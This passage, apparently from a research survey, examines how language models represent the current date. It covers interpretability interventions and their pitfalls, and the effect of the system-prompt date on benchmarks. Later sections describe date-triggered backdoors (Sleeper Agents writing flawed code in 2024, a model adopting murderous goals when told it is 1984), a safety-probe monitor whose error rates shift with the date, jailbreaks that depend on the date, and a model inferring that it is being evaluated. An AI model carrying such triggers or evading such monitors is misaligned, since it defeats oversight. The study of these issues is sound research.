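The researchers conclude that prompting can't reliably shift the associative year, and that larger models aren't consistently better. But several of these models behave differently from OLMo2-1B. In Qwen3.5-27B, the verb switches at exactly the right year for 187 target years spanning three and a half centuries. If the model always used the same tense for a given year, the switch wouldn't move with the target, so the model must be using the year in the system prompt to choose the verb. In Gemma3-4B and Qwen3.5-2B, the associative year matches the target more often than the declarative year does, so the associative year isn't always harder to shift.

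Exact matches may also understate how far the tense moves. A model that takes the year to be 2050 might still prefer "was" after "In 2050 there", because part of that year is over. Its associative year would then be 2051, and if it made the same error for every target, it would score zero. The average distance from the target would show whether Qwen3.5-4B and Qwen3.5-9B score low because of small errors like this or because their tense doesn't move.

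### Current facts

A model's answers can also imply a current year through the facts it gives as up to date. Van Adrichem and colleagues asked the OLMo2 models for the latest instance of 18 recurring events, such as the most recent host of the Winter Olympics. Base models gave the answer that was correct in 2023 for only 4% of the prompts, and one that was correct in an earlier year for 81%. Fine-tuned models gave the 2023 answer for 25% and declined to answer 54%. The years these answers imply vary widely, and most are much earlier than either the associative or the declarative year.

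A model that is told the date may still give outdated answers. *ViAdminShift* (Phan and Nguyen, 2026) tested 67 models on a reform that reduced Vietnam's 63 provinces to 34 on 1 July 2025. At least 20 had learned about the reform, but 14 of these gave the new province alone for at most 11% of plain questions about old addresses. In a follow-up with 80 addresses, the researchers put the day's date in the system prompt and turned off the models' step-by-step reasoning. Ten of 12 models still gave only the old province for 68% to 100% of the questions. Most of these models knew the new provinces but didn't use the date to choose between old and new. With reasoning on and "as of" a date at the start of the question, seven of eight models never gave only the old province. The test was small and the researchers ran each condition only once, but differences this large are unlikely to be chance.

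Attempts to make a model answer as of another year have had mixed results. *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?* (2025) instructed models to answer as if their training data had ended earlier, with some success but clear limits. *Set the Clock* (2024) fine-tuned Llama 2 to answer factual questions as of 2021 or 2022.

"The model's current date" may refer to several things that usually agree because they come from text of about the same age. A model can choose a verb's tense from the tenses that usually accompany a year, and it can answer a question about a province using whichever name is more common in the training data. When the system prompt gives the year as 2050, the model can answer "2050" by copying it. None of these answers requires a stored date that they all share, and a probe or an intervention that works for one may provide no information about the others.

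Some models might still have such a shared date. Qwen3.5-27B is the best candidate, since the system prompt changes its stated year and, about half the time, its tense. A token's activations can't depend on later tokens, so the activations at the system prompt are the same whether the user then asks for the year or gives "In 2040 there" to complete. A researcher could use DAS to find a direction in these activations, in the middle layers, that changes the stated year, and then swap the activations along that direction when the tense prompt follows. If the verb also switched tense at the new year, both answers would depend on the same representation of the present.

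## When an intervention gives a false answer

A swap can change a model's answer exactly as predicted, but through a mechanism that the model never uses when it runs normally. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) shows how this can happen when a researcher replaces only part of an activation. So if the swap proposed for Qwen3.5-27B changed the verb to match the new year, that would not be enough to show that the model normally uses a shared date.

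### A direction that borrows the year

Suppose the activation of one component of a model is two numbers, *(d, r)*. *d* is −1 for past years and +1 for future years. Later layers use only *r*, and a positive *r* makes the verb more likely to be "will". But *r* is 0 for every year, so the component doesn't affect the tense.

Let the base be a past year, (−1, 0), and the source a future year, (1, 0). We swap along the diagonal direction *v* = (1, 1)/√2, as DAS might. The projections of the base and the source onto *v* are −1/√2 and 1/√2, which differ by √2, so

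*h′ = (−1, 0) + √2 · (1, 1)/√2 = (0, 1)*

Swapping along the diagonal sets *r* to 1 and moves the verb toward "will", although *r* never carried the year. This happens because the swap takes the difference between the years along *d* and adds part of it to *r*. Swapping *d* alone gives (1, 0), which doesn't affect the verb because no later layer reads *d*. Swapping *r* alone also has no effect, because *r* is 0 in both prompts.

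The swap has the largest effect when *v* is an equal mixture of the two numbers. If *v* is (cos α, sin α), the swap sets *r* to 2 cos α sin α, which reaches its maximum of 1 when α is 45°. DAS searches for directions with strong effects, so it will tend to find such a mixture if there is one.

This could fool a researcher if the network also had a third number, *c*, equal to −1 for past years and +1 for future years. The output would be 2*r* + *c*, with "will" for positive values and "was" for negative ones. This is Makelov and colleagues' toy network, applied to dates. A past year gives −1. Swapping in *c* from a future year gives +1, and so does swapping along the diagonal of *d* and *r*, because 2 · 1 − 1 = 1. Both swaps have an IIA of 100%, but only *c* affects the verb in normal use.

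### Names in GPT-2

Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 small. They used prompts such as "Then, Mary and John went to the store. John gave a book to", where the right answer is the name that occurs only once. Wang and colleagues had already found that attention heads in layers 7 and 8 signal whether the repeated name came first or second. Heads in layers 9 to 11 then use this signal to copy the other name. The MLP in layer 8 lies between the two groups and contributes almost nothing.

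The researchers used DAS to find one direction for the name's position inside this MLP and another in the residual stream after layer 8. The MLP computes 3,072 numbers, then multiplies them by a matrix to get the 768 numbers it adds to the residual stream. The matrix therefore has a null space of at least 2,304 dimensions. These dimensions have no effect on anything later, and they correspond to *d*.

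The table shows the percentage by which each swap reduced the gap between the logits of the right and wrong names. A reduction above 100% means that GPT-2's logit for the wrong name is higher on average.

| What the swap replaces | MLP in layer 8 | Residual stream after layer 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |
| Learned direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| Direction without its null-space component | 13.5% | 127.5% |
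| Null-space component alone | 0% | 13.9% |

Replacing the MLP activation only along the learned direction removes almost half the gap, even though replacing the whole activation removes none of it. Most of the effect disappears when the direction's null-space component is taken out. In the residual stream, the effect passes both checks. At least one later layer can read each direction there, so the researchers defined the null space as the directions that three of the name-copying heads cannot read.

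Memorisation doesn't explain the result, because the test prompts had new names, objects, places and sentence templates. Makelov and colleagues also repeated the search in an MLP with random weights. They added the change that the swap caused in the random MLP's output to the real MLP's output. The direction they found reduced the gap even more than the original one, so the effect doesn't depend on anything the MLP has learned about names.

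They expect such directions in almost any MLP that lies between two components that communicate through the residual stream. For dates, that could include every MLP between the layer where the year reaches the last token and the layer that determines the verb. They therefore recommend searching in the residual stream and checking which components write to the direction and which read it.

Their other case is factual recall in GPT-2 XL. For each pair of facts, they learned a direction in the MLP activations that changed the model's answer, for example moving the Eiffel Tower from Paris to Rome. The effect disappeared when they removed the direction's null-space component, and replacing the whole MLP activation did almost nothing. They also showed that in many of the middle layers, editing a fact with ROME is nearly equivalent to intervening on one direction. Such an edit can work even if the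 edited layer never stored the fact. Van Adrichem and colleagues used ROME to change the year OLMo2 states. Their successful edits are therefore good evidence that the stated year can change without the tense changing, but not that the edited layers store the year.

### The reply

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) dispute both the experiments and the word "illusion". Several of them helped develop DAS.

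They first object that the null-space check can reject a direction that Makelov and colleagues themselves consider faithful. In the toy network with *d*, *r* and *c*, the output is 2*r* + *c*, so the only direction that affects it is (0, 2, 1). Removing the null-space component of the *c* direction, (0, −0.4, 0.8), leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2). Swapping along this remaining part has only 20% of the original effect, so *c* appears to fail the check.

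The same calculation for the misleading diagonal leaves 40% of its effect, so the check ranks the two directions in the wrong order. The 20% and 40% figures apply when the remaining vectors are left at their reduced length. Wu and colleagues write that rescaling them to length 1 makes the problem worse, but in this network a swap along the rescaled vector has the full effect in both cases, so the check fails to single out the misleading direction with or without rescaling.

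The null-space check fails here because *c* is part of the same activation as *d* and *r*. In GPT-2, the real signal bypasses the MLP through the residual stream, so a direction inside the MLP can't use it. When the activation is only *(d, r)*, removing *d* from the diagonal leaves *r*, and the effect disappears as it should. The check is therefore informative when the real signal bypasses the component, but it isn't a general test of whether a direction is faithful.

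Wu and colleagues also point out that the MLP direction changed GPT-2's answer to the other name in only 4.2% of cases, although GPT-2 gets 91.6% of the prompts right. They interpret this as a failure to find any relevant structure. They add that the share of a logit gap removed can mislead, because lowering a probability from 0.505 to 0.5025 would count as removing about half the gap. That warning is fair, but the gap here was much larger, about 3.3 logits on average, so removing 46.7% of it changes the odds between the names by a factor of nearly five. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that one component can matter without changing the answer by itself, because several components usually carry a signal together.

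The objection to the experiment on facts is stronger. Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. A direction that always produces the source's answer would pass this test, whatever it represents.

The two groups agree about where GPT-2 represents the name's position. Both found a direction in the residual stream after layer 8 that changes the answer in 70% to 75% of cases, and both found almost nothing in the MLP. They disagree about how to interpret a direction like the diagonal. One can describe the toy component as having two directions, (1, 1) and (1, −1), that both carry the year but have opposite effects on *r*, which cancel. Wu and colleagues regard such structure as a real property of the network, much as *x* − *x* + *x* is a real way to compute *x*. Makelov and colleagues think it unlikely that so many MLPs contain strong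 signals that cancel almost exactly.

This reflects a disagreement about whether layers and heads are the natural units of explanation. A suitable rotation of *(d, r, c)* makes the diagonal the axis that carries the year. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge this, but in a real model the rotation would have to mix numbers from an MLP with numbers from the residual stream. They argue that these parts do different jobs and that mixing them produces worse explanations.

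The distinction matters for predicting what a model will do, whatever terms we use. Suppose a fault flips *c* for a past year. The verb changes, but the projection onto the diagonal stays the same, so a monitor that reads the diagonal would miss the change.

### Maps that fit any algorithm

DAS can only rotate activations before it swaps part of them. A more flexible method could find years that lie along a curve, but it could also make nearly any network appear to follow nearly any rule. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that this can happen when the transformation applied to the activations can be arbitrarily complex.

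An alignment map is a reversible function from activations to a new set of numbers. The researcher applies the map, swaps some of the new numbers between two prompts, and maps the result back to an activation. Suppose an untrained network gives every prompt a different activation. The map can then work as a lookup table that gives each prompt a code made of "past" or "future" and a unique number, such as (past, 17) for "In 1960 there". Swapping in "future" from another prompt gives (future, 17), which belongs to no prompt, so the map can send it back to any unused activation, including one from which the network produces "will". The swap then changes the output as the hypothesis predicts, even though the rule about past and future is in the map and not in the network.

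The theorem has five assumptions:

- the possible inputs are countable, as strings of text are
- every layer gives different inputs different activations
- in every layer, some activation leads to each possible output
- the steps of the algorithm can be matched to the network's layers in order
- the network already solves the task

Pimentel, who also worked on this paper, had already made a similar argument about probes, noting that an untrained network's activations contain all the information in the input sentence.

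Sutter and colleagues tested whether such a map can be learned from data, since a proof that one exists doesn't show this. They trained reversible neural networks as maps and scored them on new examples, starting with Geiger and colleagues' task of comparing two pairs of objects. Even when the network under study had random weights, the most complex map reached an IIA of over 80%.

They then tested the task with two names on Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. Only the models with at least 160 million parameters learn the task. But the maps reached 100% on untrained models of every size, higher than on the small models after training. The largest model learns the task after about 3,000 training steps, but a map with eight layers had an IIA close to 100% throughout training. So the fifth assumption, that the network solves the task, doesn't seem necessary in practice.

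With linear maps, the IIA came close to 100% only in the fully trained model, and it rose roughly in line with the model's own accuracy. The same rotation applies to every prompt, so it can't move the activations for one prompt without moving those for others. This makes it much less likely to introduce a rule that the network doesn't use, so a high score depends more on how the network arranges its activations.

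The restriction assumes that the model stores the date along straight directions. Suppose a year lies at (*x*, *x*²) and later layers read only *x*². If a researcher takes the year at *x* = −0.2 and replaces its first number with 0.8, from another year, the result is (0.8, 0.04), where no year lies. The output stays the same because the second number hasn't changed, and the researcher might wrongly conclude that the model doesn't use the year. Swapping both numbers would solve the problem here, so a study of dates should try subspaces of several sizes before it reports that a swap has no effect.

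Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to decide how complex a map may be, but comparison with an untrained model provides at least a practical limit. If a map finds the rule about as easily in the untrained model as in the trained one, its success isn't evidence about what the trained model learned.

### Arbitrary answers

Intervening along a linear direction can also make a model give answers that have nothing to do with its normal behaviour. Arora, Jurafsky and Potts (2024) measured this in *CausalGym* with a control task for interventions, adapted from the random labels that Hewitt and Liang used for probes.

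Their 29 tasks consist of pairs of sentences that differ in one grammatical feature. For example, "The author near the senators" should be followed by "is", and "The authors near the senators" by "are". For each task and layer, they used each of several methods to find a direction, then replaced one sentence's projection onto that direction with the other's. They measured how much this changed the log odds between the two verbs.

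In the control task, the sentences stay the same but the right answers become "dog" and "give". A model has no reason to connect a singular subject with "dog", so a swap that produces this answer owes its success to the method. Selectivity is the effect on the real answers minus the effect on the arbitrary ones. These are the averages for Pythia-6.9B:

| Direction | Effect on log odds | Selectivity |
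|---|---|---|
| DAS | 9.95 | 2.48 |
| Linear probe | 3.42 | 3.79 |
| Difference between averages | 2.91 | 2.85 |
| Random | 0.01 | 0.02 |

DAS has almost three times the effect of the probe, but the control task removes this whole advantage because only DAS adjusts its direction to produce the required output. DAS even found effects in an untrained model. The probe's selectivity can exceed its effect because its direction may push the model slightly away from the control task's arbitrary answers.

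This is a reason for caution about the size of an effect, but not for rejecting DAS, whose selectivity is still far above that of a random direction. To test the verb tense result in OLMo2 with arbitrary answers, a researcher would refit the direction with "dog" for past years and "give" for future years. If the swap shifted the odds between these words as much as between "was" and "will", we could learn little about tense from the direction. Van Adrichem and colleagues ran five controls, but none with arbitrary answers.

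The CausalGym control keeps the real division between the two kinds of sentence, so it can't detect a direction that is overfitted to individual years. A second control could assign each year at random to "was" or "will". Because an activation has 4,096 numbers, a single direction can separate almost any random division of 3,001 years. The score might therefore be high on the training years, but it should fall to chance on years left out of training.

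Random directions are a weaker comparison than they seem. In 4,096 dimensions, a swap along a random direction typically moves an activation only about 1/64 of the distance to the other activation, so a learned direction that covers half the distance changes the activation 32 times as much. To test whether any change of that size would have the same effect, the researcher should add to each activation a random vector as long as the one the learned swap adds.

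### Activations the model never produces

In the toy network, the misleading swap sets *r* to 1, a value that no prompt produces. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* found that many kinds of intervention take activations outside their natural range. It mentions experiments that multiply a feature by up to 15. The paper distinguishes harmless departures, which don't affect later layers, from pernicious ones, which activate pathways that the model doesn't normally use.

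Steering a date can easily give a false answer about whether a model uses it, because later layers may receive activations unlike those in training. Modell's vectors were 100 times their fitted size, and Govindan and colleagues' reversed features took negative values, although a transcoder's features are normally zero or positive. Both interventions changed the models' answers, but with such unusual inputs, the changes are weaker evidence of what later layers do with an ordinary date.

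An obvious safeguard is to measure how far the changed activation lies from natural ones. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying models that score responses, uses the Mahalanobis distance

*D = √((a − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (a − μ))*

where *a* is the changed activation, *μ* is the average of natural activations, and *Σ* describes how they vary. A change counts for more in a direction where natural activations vary little. The library flags any activation with *D* above 2. It calls a flagged activation pernicious if the patch has at least 10% of the effect of changing the whole input, and harmless otherwise.

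A fixed threshold of 2 seems too strict for activations with many dimensions. If an activation's 4,096 numbers follow a Gaussian distribution, its *D* is typically about 64, so the distance would need rescaling first. It would be safer to compare *D* with the distances of natural activations that were not used to estimate *μ* and *Σ*.

Even then, distance from the natural activations can't identify the misleading swap. In the toy network, the natural activations are (−1, 0, −1) for past years and (1, 0, 1) for future ones. The faithful swap, which changes only *c*, turns a past year into (−1, 0, 1), at a distance of 2 from either. The misleading swap, along the diagonal, gives (0, 1, −1), which is only about 1.41 from the nearest. The faithful swap lands farther away because it leaves *d* at its old value, which the rest of the network doesn't use. Under the rule in *reward-lens*, this swap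 could count as pernicious because it has a large effect. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) describes the underlying difficulty that, in a real network, nobody knows in advance which interventions succeed for the right reason.

Looking at what later layers receive is more informative. They read only *r* and *c*, which are 0 and 1 for a natural future year. The faithful swap gives them the same two values, but the diagonal swap gives them 1 and −1, a combination no year produces. In GPT-2, Makelov and colleagues looked at the MLP's output along the direction that most affects the name-copying heads. This output normally depends only weakly on the order of the names, but after the swap the dependence was strong and reversed.

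A researcher could change the date from 1960 to 2060 in the model's activations, then compare the activations in later layers with those from a prompt that contains "2060". If the verb changes and the later activations become more like those from the prompt, the intervention is probably working through the computation the model normally uses. If the verb changes but the later activations change in some other way, the new verb needs another explanation.

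### Features that fit one dataset

Researchers often decide what a neuron represents by looking at the texts that activate it most. Makelov and colleagues cite *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi et al., 2021) as finding that this method can lead to conflicting interpretations in different datasets, because a neuron may respond to more than one thing.

Suppose a neuron responds to disco and also to names of chemicals. In a dataset of songs, its strongest examples would come mostly from the 1970s, so it would look like a feature for that decade. In a dataset of patents, the same neuron would look like a feature for chemistry. Someone who used only one of these datasets would find no obvious counterexample to their interpretation.

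Interventions don't remove this problem if they use the same narrow dataset. Raising the neuron's value might make the model date a song to the 1970s, which would seem to confirm the first interpretation. The same doubt applies to Gurnee and Tegmark's time neuron L19.3610, since they reported its correlation with dates for artworks and pinned it for three works. A better test would measure whether the neuron's activation also correlates with the dates of people, laws or inventions, and whether pinning it changes the model's answers about them.

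The range of prompt wordings can be just as narrow. A direction learned from "In 1960 there" may depend on that three-word pattern, and testing new years in the same pattern won't show whether it does. Van Adrichem and colleagues' swaps had a weaker effect when the prompt was written in capitals. New templates should also put the year in a different position, as in "The library that opened in 1960", and use verbs other than the five in the original measurement.

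### Checks for a study of dates

Test pairs that weren't used in training can still contain years that were. If a researcher draws 20,480 training pairs at random from the years 1000 to 4000, each year occurs about 14 times, so almost every year in the test pairs will have appeared in training. As with probes, researchers should hold out whole blocks of years for testing, such as every year that starts with "197", and not just years chosen at random. They should also hold out some years on each side of the point where the verb changes.

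An intervention may also change much more than the answer about the date. Sadeghi and Becker measure side effects by the average Kullback–Leibler divergence

*K = average over neutral sentences of Σ p₀ log(p₀ / p₁)*

where *p₀* and *p₁* are the probabilities of each possible next token without and with the intervention. *K* is zero if the predictions stay the same. They caution that two interventions with equal *K* on neutral text may still disrupt a particular task by different amounts, so a study of dates also needs questions about other numbers and about grammar.

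| What may have gone wrong | Check to report | Result expected if the model uses the year |
|---|---|---|
| Any change of this size alters the answer | Random directions, and random vectors as long as the actual change | Answers don't move to the intended year |
| The direction borrows the year from numbers that nothing reads | Remove the null-space component, and swap the whole component | The effect remains |
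| The method can impose any rule | Fit it to an untrained model and to arbitrary answers | A much smaller shift in log odds |
| The activation activates an unusual route | Compare later layers with those for a natural prompt | They move toward the activations for the intended year |
| The direction fits one dataset or phrase | New templates and new kinds of text | A similar effect |
| The direction has memorised years | Leave out blocks of years, including some near the boundary | A similar effect on the missing years |
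| The intervention changes something broader than the date | *K* on neutral text, and questions about numbers and grammar | Little change |

The score for the untrained model should compare only "was" and "will", as with OLMo2. In the residual stream, the result of the null-space check depends on which later components the researcher considers.

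## Behaviour triggered by dates

A chat template is the code that puts messages into the format used in a model's training. The templates of many recent models, including ones from Meta, Mistral, IBM and OpenAI, also automatically write the current date into the system prompt. If such a model answers differently tomorrow and nothing else has changed, the date caused the difference. That doesn't show that the model represented the date and acted on it, because a new date changes the prompt's tokens, and changing any token can alter an answer.

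### The same test on another day

Zahran, Fouda and Khasawneh (2026), in *The Date You Didn't Set*, measured the effect in six models with 3 to 24 billion parameters. Each model answered the same 96 items from each of four benchmarks under nine dates between 2024 and 2026. The benchmarks were multiple-choice exam questions (MMLU), maths word problems (GSM8K), instructions with checkable requirements (IFEval) and programming tasks (HumanEval). Repeated runs with the same date gave identical text, so any difference in output between two dates came from the date.

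From one date to another, a median of 6.6% of items switched between correct and incorrect. Accuracy changed by a median of only 2.3 points, because most of the switches cancelled out. It would change by almost as much if each switch were equally likely to help or hurt. In that case, *k* switches would produce an average net change of about 0.8√*k* answers. Here *k* is about 6.3, which gives 2.0 answers, or 2.1 points.

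For a noise baseline, Zahran and colleagues kept the date and changed the batch size, which is the number of prompts that the hardware processes together. This affects only rounding errors. The table gives the percentage of items that switched:

| Model | Batch size | Next day | Two dates in 2024–2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 5.5 | 4.2 | 8.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.7 | 3.6 | 6.3 |
| SmolLM3-3B | 16.4 | 16.0 | 15.9 |
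| Granite-3.3-8B | 4.9 | 6.1 | 5.9 |
| Mistral-24B | 2.9 | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| gpt-oss-20B | 8.6 | 8.9 | 9.5 |

In the last four models, moving the date by one day switches about as many answers as moving it by months or years. The one-day moves always stayed within the same year, so neither the year nor whether it is past or future can explain the switches they caused.

In the Llama models, by contrast, a one-day change switches only about half as many answers as a larger one. The month accounts for 41% to 63% of the variation in how far a date shifts their output, and January dates shift Llama-3.2-3B's output most. This may be because January is close to December 2023, the end of the training data according to Llama's template, or because it is the month farthest from July, the month of the comparison date. Zahran and colleagues can't separate the two explanations.

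In *Dating the Model*, Sanz-Guerrero, Bui and colleagues (2026) ran nine models on six datasets with dates from across 2024. The gap between the best and worst dates averaged 2.5 points on multiple-choice questions, 4.8 on programming and 7.8 on maths, with a maximum of 14.4 for GPT-OSS 120B on maths. These gaps compare the extremes of a whole year, so two arbitrary dates usually differ by much less. For Llama 3.1 8B on MMLU, the gap was 2.1 points, but the standard deviation across dates was about half a point (0.78% of the average accuracy).

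Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues conclude that the date matters more than batch size (0.61%), numerical precision (0.52%) or the type of graphics processor (0.48%). This ranking is uncertain because they tried only eight batch sizes, three precisions and three processors. A standard deviation estimated from eight values is uncertain by about a quarter, and one from three values by about half. Comparing the date with six wordings of the system prompt, which also gave 0.78%, is more informative. For this model and benchmark, changing the date has about the same effect as rewording the system prompt.

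The results also showed no calendar pattern in accuracy. The median correlation between date and accuracy was 0.02. When two models were compared on the same dataset, changing the date moved both accuracies in the same direction 51% of the time, about what chance would produce. The answers that changed were mostly ones in which the model had low confidence. Llama 3.1 8B gave its chosen answer an average probability of 42% on questions where the answer depended on the date, and 84% on the others. When two answers have nearly equal probabilities, almost any change to the prompt can change which one the model chooses. Long answers are more sensitive to prompt changes because one different word near the start can lead to a different solution.

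### Dates that do more harm

Zahran and colleagues also searched about 3.7 million date strings for the ones that change a model's output most. Only the two Llama models lost a statistically significant amount of accuracy. With the date 17 January 3846, Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on MMLU fell by 36.5 points, mostly because the model refused to answer. The drop depends on the particular combination of day, month and year. The year alone can't explain it, even though some of the refusals mention 3846, because accuracy rose by a point with the date 14 July 3846.

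Llama-3.2-3B gives more reason to think that the calendar matters. When Zahran and colleagues kept the day at 14 July and varied the year, its IFEval accuracy fell by 5 to 21 points for years from 1800 to 1990 and recovered by 2000. Sensitivity to arbitrary strings would be unlikely to affect a whole band of years in this way. The model might be reacting to a present that comes before the end of its own training data. To test this, they changed the cutoff date printed in the template and measured how many points of accuracy two harmful dates still cost:

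| Cutoff in the template | MMLU, 25 February 1941 | IFEval, 28 September 1963 |
|---|---|---|
| December 2023 (original) | 18.8 | 20.8 |
| 1900 | 0.0 | 5.2 |
| 3000 | 7.3 | 12.5 |
| None | 7.3 | 3.1 |

Moving the cutoff to 1900, before both dates, removes most of the loss, as this explanation predicts. The explanation also predicts that moving the cutoff to 3000 would leave the loss in place, since both dates still come before it, but this change removed 40% to 61% of the loss. A cutoff in the year 3000 is odd, and each figure is based on only 96 items, so the experiment shows that the cutoff line matters but not that the model compares two dates.

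A stated date can also shift answers towards what was correct on that date. In the study of Vietnam's provincial reform described earlier, Phan and Nguyen told models that the day was 1 January 2025, six months before the reform. For wards whose provinces the reform had merged into others, every model then gave only the old province in 80% to 100% of cases. Without a date, Claude Opus 5.5 had done so in only 6% of cases. The meaning of the date clearly matters, because random disturbance wouldn't favour the province that was correct on that day. The model might compare the date with that of the reform, or it might have learned that older dates go with older names.

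### A monitor that shifts with the date

A researcher can use a probe as a monitor that flags a prompt when its score exceeds a threshold. Zahran and colleagues trained such probes to detect harmful requests from Llama-3.2-3B's activations, with 26 April 2026 as the date in every training prompt. They set the threshold so that the probes flagged 1% of harmless prompts, then changed only the date. These are averages for the linear probes in the second half of the layers:

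| Date in the system prompt | Harmless prompts flagged | Harmful prompts missed |
|---|---|---|
| 26 April 2026 | 1.0% | 2.4% |
| Eight dates in 2024–2026 that shift the output most | 0.55–0.60% | 3.7–4.4% |
| 28 September 1963 | 11.6% | 0.5% |

The two kinds of error move in opposite directions, which suggests a simple explanation. Suppose the new date adds the same vector *δ* to the activation of every prompt. The score then becomes

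*w·(h + δ) + b = (w·h + b) + w·δ*

Every score changes by *w·δ*. A positive change makes the monitor flag more harmless prompts and miss fewer harmful ones, and a negative change does the reverse. The monitor could separate harmful from harmless prompts as well as before and still need a new threshold for each date. Zahran and colleagues chose this group of layers after seeing the results, so the size of the effect is less certain than its direction.

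They also found that some prompts that had got a model past its safety training under one date failed under others. They had kept only prompts that worked under the original date, so almost any change to the input would probably make some of them fail. By contrast, no date from 2024 to 2026 significantly changed how often the models refused harmless requests.

### Models trained to switch in 2024

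None of the developers in these experiments meant the model to depend on the date, but researchers have also built date triggers on purpose. In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger, Denison and colleagues (2024) trained models to write secure code when the prompt gives the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gives 2024. The trigger still worked after standard safety training, including reinforcement learning and training on prompts designed to provoke bad behaviour.

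This shows that the date in the input controls the behaviour, but not by what mechanism. Anything that distinguishes the two kinds of training prompt could trigger it. The model might recognise the digits "2024", represent a year and check its value, classify the year as in the future, or infer that it is no longer in training.

Researchers at Anthropic (2024) then looked for signs of the coming switch in these models' activations. They gave a model the question "Are you doing something dangerous?" once with the answer "yes" and once with "no", and subtracted one activation from the other to get a direction. They used no examples of the trigger or of flawed code to find this direction. For each new prompt, they projected the activation at the last token onto it before the model wrote anything.

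The projection separated prompts that would lead to flawed code from other prompts with an AUROC above 99%. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen prompt from the first group scores higher than one from the second, so 50% is chance. When the researchers repeated the procedure on Claude 2 without the special training, the direction did not separate the two groups.

It would be easy to take this for a date probe, since on coding questions it distinguishes 2024 from 2023 almost perfectly. But the models insert flaws only in code. On other questions, the projection was nearly the same for both years. Let *y* be 1 for 2024 and 0 for 2023, and let *q* be 1 for a coding question and 0 for any other. The behaviour depends on

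*s = y · q*

On coding questions, *s* equals *y*, so a probe that reads *s* also gives the year. On other questions, *s* is always 0, so it gives no information about the year. The projection behaves like *s*, so it tracks the upcoming switch in behaviour rather than the date.

The year may still be present in the activations for other questions, along a direction where activations vary little. Anthropic's main measure compares the distance between the average activations for the two years with the overall spread of activations, so it could easily miss a small but consistent difference.

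The direction's name also means less than it seems to. Questions unrelated to danger but with an obvious true answer gave directions with an AUROC of up to 98.7%, and the best of 1,000 random directions reached 95.3%. The activations before flawed and normal code are apparently so far apart that many directions separate them. Anthropic suggests that this separation may be an artefact of how the researchers trained the switch into the models, in which case a model that developed such behaviour by itself might be much harder to monitor.

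Anthropic's post reports no intervention on the direction, so it doesn't show that the direction causes the switch. A review, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), argues that this matters little for detection. That is reasonable as long as the monitor is used on the same kind of trigger. If someone changed the trigger or trained the model further, a direction that is only correlated with the switch could stop predicting it.

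### Future events and the year 1984

A trigger can depend on time without containing a date. In *Future Events as Backdoor Triggers*, Price, Panickssery and colleagues (2024) trained models to switch behaviour when they read news headlines from after the end of their training data. Probes on the models' activations distinguished past from future events with 90% accuracy. The researchers also built a steering vector meant to represent the date, and adding it changed how often the models switched behaviour.

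The steering result is the most direct evidence that a trained date trigger might use an internal representation of time. But headlines from different years also differ in topics and names, and later ones are less familiar to the model, so a vector computed from them could contain any of these differences, as with the vectors for historical periods described earlier. A vector for unfamiliar topics from the past would be a useful comparison, in addition to the usual random vector. Training on examples of helpful and harmless answers removed these date triggers more easily than simpler triggers, although the difference was smaller in the largest model tested.

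Betley, Cocola and colleagues (2025) showed in *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* that a model can acquire a date trigger that appears nowhere in its fine-tuning data. They fine-tuned a model on the benevolent goals of the robot in the later *Terminator* films. When they told this model that the year was 1984, the year of the first film, it adopted the murderous goals of that film's robot. Since it can't have memorised this response during fine-tuning, it must have drawn on what it already knew about the films. It could have treated 1984 as a date or simply associated the digits with the first film.

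In another of their experiments, fine-tuning on outdated bird names made a model behave as if it lived in the nineteenth century, even in conversations unrelated to birds. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (2026) uses the same behaviour as a target for fine-tuning. Its 81 test prompts include "What year is it right now?" and indirect questions such as how to tell whether a storm is coming. The indirect questions are useful because a model could give old-fashioned answers by imitating a Victorian writer, without any particular year in its activations. If the researcher changed the stated year to 2020 and the model still recommended watching the birds for signs of rain, the style wouldn't depend on the year.

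### Triggers made of fixed strings

No one appears to have traced a date trigger through a model as thoroughly as the greater-than circuit was traced in GPT-2. The closest work from 2026 examines a trigger unrelated to time, a nine-token Latin phrase that makes models in the open Gaperon family switch from English to French. The developers planted the phrase in the training data.

*Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) describes how the phrase triggers French in the version with 8 billion parameters. In the first 10% to 20% of the layers, attention heads combine the phrase's tokens into a signal at the last token. The signal then travels along the residual stream, and the MLP in the last layer turns it into higher logits for French words. In most of the later layers, linear probes for language still classify the activation as English.

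This route seems to conflict with an earlier finding, summarised in *LLM Forensics* (2026), that such triggers reuse parts of the model that already process language. Both can be true if the trigger passes through some of the same components but uses different directions in the residual stream. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (2026), which studied three sizes of Gaperon, cautions that other kinds of trigger may work differently.

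If a trained "2024" trigger worked like the Latin phrase, a signal that its tokens are present could reach the output without passing through the directions that normally represent years. A year probe could then read 2024 correctly, but changing what it reads would not affect the switch in behaviour.

### A test or the real thing

A date can also affect behaviour by changing whether the model treats a situation as a test. *Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated* describes a conversation in which Google's Gemini 3 was editing a newsletter, with a system prompt that gave the date as 18 November 2025. In its written reasoning, the model treated this date as in the future and the newsletter as fiction. *Gemini's hypothetical present* quotes similar reasoning about 2026, including the possibility that the system clock was wrong.

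Such reasoning suggests that the date influenced the model, but a model's written reasons may not be what caused its behaviour. The newsletter also mentioned GPT-5, which Gemini took to be invented, so the date wasn't the only clue. Changing the date to 2024 and leaving the newsletter unchanged would show how much the date contributes.

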